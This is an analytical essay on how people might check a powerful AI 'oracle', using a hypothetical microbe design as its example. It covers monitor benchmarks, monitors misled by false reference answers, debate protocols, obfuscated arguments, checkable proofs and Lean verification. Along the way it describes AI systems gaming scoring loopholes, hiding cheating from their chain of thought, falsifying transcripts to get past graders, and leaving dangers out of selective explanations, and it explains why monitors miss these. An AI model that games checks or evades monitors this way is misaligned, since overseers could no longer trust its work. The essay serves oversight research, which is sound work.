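Today's AI monitors do part of an auditor's job, since they read a record and flag problems. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples. Each example of misbehaviour came with an acceptable response to the same request, so a monitor couldn't do well by reacting to the topic. The misbehaviour was of three kinds:

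- breaking a safety rule or exceeding a permission, such as writing insecure code
- letting a hint or the user's opinion sway the answer
- exploiting a loophole in how the task was scored

The best monitors missed fewer than 10% of the bad examples, and the worst missed about 70%. Monitors that missed fewer tended to raise more false alarms, though the correlation was only moderate (−0.54). Broken safety rules were the easiest to catch, because the offending text is usually visible. The monitors often missed answers swayed by a hint, whose influence can be spread over the whole chain of thought.

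Yang and colleagues also tried to train a better monitor, starting with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, that missed 59% of the insecure code. After training on examples of insecure code, it missed none and raised false alarms on only 3% of the acceptable code. But the share it missed of programming cases where a model had exploited a loophole rose from 49% to 86%. After training on the full collection of 153,581 examples, it still missed 70% of those cases. Apparently it had learned what the training examples looked like and accepted anything that looked different. A company that trained an auditor on every known hazard of synthetic microbes might likewise make it worse at noticing a new one.

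Yang and colleagues' miss rates are weak evidence about the best monitors available now, because their study dates from January 2026 and mostly used monitors that were cheap to run. Less intelligent monitors can also succeed in some cases. Baker and colleagues showed that a weaker model could catch a stronger one that had written out its plan to cheat. A weak auditor seems to do well when the problem appears openly in the record, but the dilemma concerns an oracle that takes care not to reveal it openly.

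*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer" that is closer to the auditor of 2012. It is a model trained to answer questions about another model, the assistant. The researchers had the observer reason and then state the probability that the assistant had behaved in a certain way. They scored it by how often it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case of the behaviour than to a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. At first the observer did about as well as asking the assistant follow-up questions. After it practised predicting the answers to questions about the assistant, including what would have happened in altered circumstances, it scored 0.823. GLM-5.3, a much larger model that read the transcript, scored 0.822.

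A specialist auditor can match a much bigger general one. The specialist was better than GLM-5.3 at detecting flattery and worse in a test called Harm Pressure. But a score of 0.82 means that in nearly one pair in five, the innocent case looked more suspicious than the guilty one.

### Checking the argument or only the conclusion

A more capable auditor might still check only whether the conclusion is right, without following the argument. Yeadon and colleagues tested for this using 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for difficult physics questions. They planted no errors, but 83 solutions had a wrong answer and 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step. The other 130 were sound. Physicists checked most of the solutions, two language models checked all of them in a structured debate, and the lead author settled the disagreements.

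Eight models, from weak to very strong, then served as monitors and looked for the first false step in each solution, sometimes with the correct answer and sometimes without it. One of the monitors, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions.

| Average over the eight monitors | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions flagged | 61.9% | 83.6% |
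| Sound solutions cleared | 65.5% | 75.7% |
| First false step correctly located | 26.1% | 37.9% |

Monitors given the correct answer caught more flawed solutions, but nearly all of the gain came from solutions with wrong answers, which a monitor can flag without reading the working. The share of these that they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the share fell by 8.3 points, though with so few solutions this could easily be chance. A rule that flags every solution with a wrong answer would have beaten the average monitor overall, even though it would have missed all 24 of these.

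Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors solutions with wrong answers and told them those answers were known to be correct. The share of solutions they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer to check against. In 177 cases, a monitor with no answer to check against had located the exact false step. In 98 of those cases, the monitor judged the solution free of error when told the wrong answer was correct.

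False answers also misled the monitors about sound solutions. When the monitors received a sound solution and a contradictory answer falsely labeled "correct", the share of these solutions they flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they reported an error in a particular step that had none. An auditor that does this would give the biologist a specific but false reason to reject a good microbe.

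Greater capability helped the monitors only when they had honest information. Without an answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of the solutions used in the first lie, and Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83.3%. When they believed the wrong answers were correct, they flagged 26.8% and 19.2%. Even the weak monitors had flagged more than this without an answer.

It isn't foolish to trust an answer labelled as correct. No one would deliberately give a real auditor false certificates, but reference answers can be wrong by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. The errors in the 24 solutions were also mostly harmless. Only two solutions had a false step that the answer depended on, and nobody had tried to hide any of the errors.

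Nobody has a certified answer about the bacon microbe to give the auditor, so the relevant column is the one without the correct answer. There, Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and cleared 96% of the sound ones. That is good enough to be useful, and it suggests that a strong auditor can check some technical reasoning. But if people tell the auditor that trials have confirmed the microbe makes good bacon, it will have been told that the conclusion is correct and may be less inclined to question the rest.

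### More auditors, raw logs and the electricity bill

The auditor's defenders in 2012 had several replies to the dilemma. One was to use more than one auditor, each with a different method. Suppose that each of three auditors misses 30% of dangerous records. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

of them. If they make the same mistakes, all three miss 30%, and the extra auditors add nothing. There is also a price. If each raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless records, and these mistakes are unrelated, at least one of the three objects to 27% of the harmless records.

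The evidence so far suggests that language models make related mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues lied to seven monitors from six companies, and both lies moved all seven in the same direction. Li and colleagues' jury, which accepted the impossible claim about null characters, consisted of three OpenAI models. Of 34 security analyses that people had judged incorrect, it called only four incorrect and mostly chose "partially correct" instead. With stricter instructions, it called almost nothing correct. Two people with the same material agreed with each other far more than the jury agreed with either of them.

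The 2012 reply was better than this because it called for different auditing schemes, not just more auditors. One auditor could read the chain of thought, another the simulator's log, and a third the model's activations. Even if an oracle had learned to write innocent-looking reasoning, the log would still show a river simulation that needed explaining. Using several auditors also makes secret cooperation harder, as long as their designers don't make them all alike.

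Another reply was that people could inspect parts of the raw log without going through the auditor. If the auditor's report cited a log entry for every statement, the biologist could check any statement she doubted. The citations would do little to help her find what the auditor left out, because they wouldn't point her to the omitted entries. When Yang and colleagues made their monitors quote the evidence for each accusation, the monitors missed fewer broken safety rules but raised far more false alarms. Quoting evidence did little to help with answers that a hint had swayed, where there may be no single passage to quote.

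Raw logs are most useful when they are short and every entry has an exact meaning. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a system for proving theorems in which a language model chooses each step from a fixed set of operations, and other software carries out the step and checks the result. The system saves all of this to disk, and a proof takes about six choices on average. People can see what the model chose without relying on its own account, though not why it chose that. The reasons hardly matter in a proof, since each step is either valid or not. A log of microbe designs could be equally exact about which simulations the oracle ran, but the oracle's reasons for preferring design C would still be in ordinary language or not recorded at all.

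The defenders also thought the auditor would see the trickery itself, since the oracle would have to reason about how to hide things, and that reasoning would be in the log. This has sometimes worked. In the Hugging Face case, investigators found where the agents had tested their method for falsifying transcripts. But the approach fails if the oracle doesn't write its reasoning down, like the model that Baker and colleagues trained with a penalty, which kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. One defender hoped to keep the oracle ignorant of how the logging and auditing worked. But the Hugging Face agents falsified output to get past a grader that didn't exist, so ignorance may make such attempts clumsier without preventing them.

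The most unusual reply was that the auditor could detect trickery from the power consumed or the heat given off, because tricking the auditor requires a strictly larger search than answering honestly. This argument has some merit. Suppose one design in 1,000 makes good bacon, and one in 100 of those is also harmful in a way that the auditor won't notice. An oracle trying designs at random would need about 1,000 attempts to find a good design and about 100,000 to find one that is also harmful in this way, a hundredfold increase that would be obvious on any power meter.

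But an honest oracle looking for the best microbe, and not just the first good one, may also try 100,000 designs and use the same amount of electricity. A capable oracle also doesn't have to search at random. Metering electricity helps only if someone knows roughly how much computing an honest answer should take, which is unlikely for a question that nobody has answered before. The oracle might also need no extra search when it answers, because training can do the searching in advance. The programming model that Wen and colleagues studied had already learned to write wrong programs that passed people's tests, so it didn't have to work out how to get past the person checking each new program.

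## Checking a long argument by reading a small part of it

Suppose the oracle supports its microbe with an argument of 10,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and a biologist has time to read 100. If she picks them at random, her chance of reading the bad one is

100 / 10,000 = 1%

and for an even chance she would have to read 5,000. *Tools versus agents* described spot checks as better than nothing, and for a single flaw in a long argument they are barely that.

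Checking a random sample of steps works much better on arguments that fail only when many steps are wrong than on chains of deductions, where one wrong step is enough. A conclusion based on hundreds of separate field trials is an argument of the first kind, because a few botched trials don't matter. If 100 of an argument's 10,000 steps were wrong, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 64% of the time. With 300 wrong steps, it would do so 95% of the time.

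To catch a single bad link without reading everything, the biologist needs somebody else to do more of the work.

### A second AI that points to the flaw

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The AIs take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. (In the for-and-against format that researchers tested on readers, a single system wrote both sides and had no such reason.)

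The oracle first states what its 10,000-step argument has established by step 5,000. Its opponent then says which half contains the mistake. If the conclusion is false, at least one half must contain a mistake, whatever the oracle says about the midpoint, because two sound halves would make the conclusion true. The oracle next states what it has established by the midpoint of the disputed half, and the opponent chooses again. The disputed part shrinks from 10,000 steps to 5,000, then 2,500, and after 14 choices the biologist has only one step to judge. An argument a thousand times longer would take only ten more choices.

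Debate also suits arguments that branch, such as Deep Blue's tree of billions of chess positions. One AI claims that moving the pawn is best, the other plays the reply it thinks refutes this, and they continue until the judge can assess the position. The judge sees only one line of play, but it is informative because both sides had an incentive to choose their strongest moves.

Irving and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a judge with limited time can check once someone supplies them. By watching two perfect debaters, the same judge could get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

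In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few of the image's pixels. When two AIs competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes later experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), some with human debaters and some with language models. The debaters had a long article and used short quotations from it to try to convince a judge of the answer to a question about it. Debate worked fairly well, but reading tests suit it because the evidence is in the article and quotations are easy to check.

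The halving method also needs an opponent that tries to find the flaw and is able to. Two AIs from the same company might cooperate instead, which was also the worry about intelligent auditors. The judge must understand the last step with very little context and judge it correctly, because the whole debate depends on that judgment. For example, the people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in would have struggled to judge a last step that read "bind forge".

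### When neither side can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters used many tricks, and the researchers found ways to counter many of them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, the remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement, so that the opponent could question that copy, which wouldn't know how the debate had gone since.

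They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, where both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, the 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who says it has none can pick a number *X* and claim that no prime factor lies below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number, and that is extremely hard.

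If the oracle's 10,000 steps were like this, its opponent would have to guess each time which half contained the bad step. The debate would end at that step only once in 10,000 tries, so it would be a hundred times less likely to find it than reading 100 steps at random.

The judge can't side with a debater just because they insist there is a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Checking a few steps is unlikely to tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is also right.

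Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example itself would defeat a judge. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof of the quick test would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a mistake would be evidence that the proof is correct. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and these looked much like honest arguments. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. They drew two as trees, and each already had about 30 claims when less than half complete. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

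This could easily happen with the microbe. Suppose the opponent has learned from data on thousands of organisms that microbes of this kind thrive in rivers. It may be right but unable to identify which of the oracle's steps is false, because it didn't reach its conclusion by going through those steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments whose flaws random checking would have found, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to invalidate it.

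### Two repairs and what they guarantee

In doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2024), the oracle must write out its whole argument in steps that people could judge. The opponent reads all of it and names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. An obfuscated argument fails because its author can't leave out the hard part. In the RSA example, the dishonest debater would have to set out the full search for factors, which is far too long to write.

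If an AI needs *T* steps to solve a problem, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to

*T* log *T*

to win the debate, or about 133,000 for 10,000 steps (taking logarithms to base 2). The number of human judgements stays the same however large *T* becomes. The theorem holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, and "doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work. But it applies only where an argument exists that people could in principle have checked by reading all of it. For a design that the oracle arrived at by something like intuition, there may be no such argument.

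The basic theorem assumes that human judgement gives a definite yes or no, and a second theorem allows for disagreement between people. Suppose an AI is reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out one study because it predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its method. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the AI wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. Under these rules, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that rate.

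For this version, the result mustn't be too sensitive to small changes in people's opinions. An average of 1,000 yes-or-no answers barely moves if one person changes their mind, but whether the number of yeses is odd or even flips every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*, and the number of human judgements depends on *K* but not on the length of the argument. A fixed number can still be a large one. With *K* = 1, the printed protocol has the judge collect

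192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

opinions on the disputed step. Nobody tried to make the constants in this proof small, and a practical version could settle for a much rougher poll.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check an argument without writing all of it out. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. Another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low and splits that claim further. This repeats until a person judges the last claim. The prover earns a reward for correctly pointing out errors in the estimator's probabilities.

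Suppose the prover offers 100 claims, and both AIs know that exactly one is false but not which. In an ordinary debate, the opponent can't point to the false claim. Here the estimator can honestly and consistently say that each claim is 99% likely to be true and that they are certainly not all true. To win much, the prover would have to point to a claim where 99% is badly wrong, and it doesn't know of one.

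The main theorem compares the prover's average reward when it is honest with the most it can get otherwise. Let *d* be the number of levels in the argument, and let *ρ* measure how much the argument depends on any one claim. On almost every question, a prover that knows the answers to all of its smaller claims and uses a stable argument can earn at least

1 / *ρ*^(*d*+1)

against any estimator, however powerful. If a prover gives the right answer to a share *a* of the questions, some estimator can hold its average reward to at most

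*a* / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

even if the arguments are obfuscated. The estimator can make the margin *η* smaller by doing more computation, but never needs vastly more than the prover. A prover that is right about 70% of the questions therefore can't earn as much as one that is always right, as long as *η* is small. This is a promise about averages over many questions, so it is more use for training an honest oracle than for deciding whether to trust it about one microbe.

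An argument is stable if small doubts about the separate claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, serious flaws in a sixth of all studies still wouldn't overturn the majority, and *ρ* is 4. But if a conclusion needs all of 100 claims to be true, a 1% doubt about each could be enough to leave the conclusion completely in doubt, and *ρ* is 100. That is as unstable as an argument with 100 claims can be, and a chain of 10,000 deductions has the same weakness. The protocol gives up such arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. It saves work only when the argument is very stable, which is also when spot checks work best.

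The first version of the theorem defined stability wrongly, which made the proof invalid. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what developers would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI honest: that the AI has become good at debating, that being good at debating means it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest once people are using it, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The last condition is easier to meet for a research assistant that answers thousands of small questions than for work on an organism that can multiply.

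### Proofs that spread their errors

If the author of a proof first rewrites it so that a single error shows up almost everywhere, a reader can also check it without an opponent, by looking at a few random places.

Rewriting a record can spread a small error across much of it. For example, a record of three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, can be rewritten as eight bits, one for each way of choosing some of the three (including choosing none). Each new bit records whether the chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. If somebody changes *a*, the entries for *a*, *ab*, *ac* and *abc* all change, which is four out of eight. Any change to the original three bits alters exactly half of the eight. The same is true for a record of 10,000 bits, so if one bit has been changed, checking one random entry in the rewritten version has an even chance of revealing it, compared with one in 10,000 for checking one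 random bit of the original.

This particular code would need 2^10,000 entries for 10,000 bits, so computer scientists use much shorter ones. They also build in tests that the text really is in the code and that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. The result is a probabilistically checkable proof. According to a theorem from the 1990s, which the 2024 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarises, anyone can rewrite a proof that a computer can check in reasonable time so that reading just three randomly chosen bits is a meaningful test. Suppose that each test catches a false proof a third of the time. Twenty tests read 60 bits and miss it with a probability of

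(2/3)^20 ≈ 0.03%

whether the proof has 10,000 steps or 10 billion. Reading 60 of the original 10,000 steps would miss a single error 99.4% of the time.

To use the theorem, the biologist would need a formal statement of what the proof proves and an exact rule for what counts as a valid step. The rewriting uses that rule to turn "this step follows from those" into arithmetic on bits. If some steps depend on whether a person would find them acceptable, there is no rule to convert. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false once a proof may consult this kind of judgement, so they turned to competing AIs, which can argue about what a person would say.

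### Letting a program read every step

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids the need to read selectively, because a computer checks the whole proof. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in an exact language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, even if a deceptive AI wrote the proof. Nobody needs a rationale or a record of how the AI found the proof, and the proof can be too long for any human to read.

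Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean is slow and takes specialised skill. However, Lean's shared library now holds hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems, and language models increasingly do the translating.

In August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had published solutions to ten longstanding problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with a 249-page manuscript and complete Lean proofs. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the published files contained no "sorry". An accompanying file lists the twelve main results in formal terms. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, points out that a reader can check whether the formal results match the claims by reading these twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

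OpenAI's release on 6 October 2026 was much larger and less thoroughly checked. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. People would have to check the rest by reading the arguments.

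OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A proof assistant would catch this sort of mistake, which human readers tend to miss.

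Most of the manuscripts were unchecked, and readers soon had the same difficulties with them as with a full record of reasoning. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, called even the roughly 40 pages of abstracts overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven that seemed relevant to him, and only one with a formal check. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain possibly serious errors. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

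Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the formal statement. It doesn't show that the result is new or interesting, or that the statement matches its English description. Suppose an oracle proves in Lean that every microbe design on a certain list dies in fresh water. If the list is empty, the theorem is true and the proof is valid, but we learn nothing about microbes. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

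Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Those failures are like the designs the oracle rejected. They don't affect whether a checked proof is right, but without them it is hard to tell how far to trust the model's unchecked proofs.

### Rewarding explanations that others can use

Developers can also try to train an AI to give answers that are easier to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) place this work in the tradition of interactive proofs, where a powerful prover has to convince a much weaker checker. They cite Kirchner and colleagues (2024), among others, for using the approach to make a model's output easier to follow, and other researchers for using it to prove that outputs are correct.

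The AI may learn to convince the checker instead of giving it something to check. Wen and colleagues' programming model did this when its reward depended on passing two simple tests. A developer can counter this by rewarding only answers that the checker accepts and that are known to be right, and by training the checker on wrong answers that another AI has tried to make convincing. Both measures need questions with known answers, so the developer has to hope that an AI trained to explain one subject clearly, such as algebra, will be as clear about others, such as microbes.

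Stuart Armstrong, who helped to design the counterfactual oracle, proposed a way to test whether an explanation has taught its reader anything. One AI explains to a person what would happen if, say, people built the microbe. A second AI receives a randomly chosen technical question on the subject and rephrases it so that the person can answer yes or no. Both AIs earn a score for the accuracy of the person's answer. The first AI doesn't know which question will come up, so it does best by giving the person a good general understanding. The second AI may not question the person freely, because it could then extract a hidden message that the person had carried without understanding it. To save time, people would run the test on only about one in a thousand explanations.

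A selective rationale does badly on this test if the questions cover what it left out. The effect may be small, though. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 possible questions concern rivers, and that a person who has heard nothing about rivers gets half of them right by guessing. Leaving out rivers then costs the AI

(5 / 10,000) × ½ = 0.025%

of its average score. If the person has patience for only a few pages, the AI may earn more by spending them on fat content. People could include more questions about dangers, but then they are back to deciding in advance which dangers matter. The scoring also requires the true answers, which for a new microbe somebody can get only by experiment. And the test assumes that the first AI can't manipulate the person into giving right answers without understanding them.

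### What is left for the microbe

"This microbe does nothing else harmful" has no formal statement, so there can be no formal proof of it to check, either with Lean or by reading three random bits. People can state narrower claims exactly. One is that the genome contains none of the toxin genes on a given list, which a simple search can confirm. Another is that, in a mathematical model of the microbe's metabolism, it can't grow without a nutrient found only in the factory. A computer could check a proof of that, however long, and the biologist would only have to decide whether the model describes the real organism. She could find out by trying to grow the microbe without the nutrient.

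Debate can help with the broader claim because it needs only a judge who can settle the point in dispute. In Fok and Weld's maze, a single route disproves the claim that there is no way through. Likewise, an opponent can refute the claim that the microbe is harmless by naming one harm, such as "it thrives in rivers". The biologist can then test this by putting the microbe in a sealed tank of river water. If the opponent earns its reward only when the test confirms the harm, it has little to gain from frightening her with objections it expects to fail. The opponent also doesn't have to find the faulty step in the oracle's argument, so obfuscation gives the oracle much less protection.

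When the opponent finds nothing, the biologist has to know how good it is at finding things. Suppose that one design in ten is dangerous, that the opponent finds four in five of the dangers, and that the tank test never raises a false alarm. The chance that a design is dangerous after the opponent has found nothing is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

She could estimate the four in five by giving the opponent older designs whose dangers people discovered only after they caused harm, without telling it what the dangers were. The estimate would hold for similar dangers if the opponent hadn't already read about these ones and tried as hard as it would on a new design.
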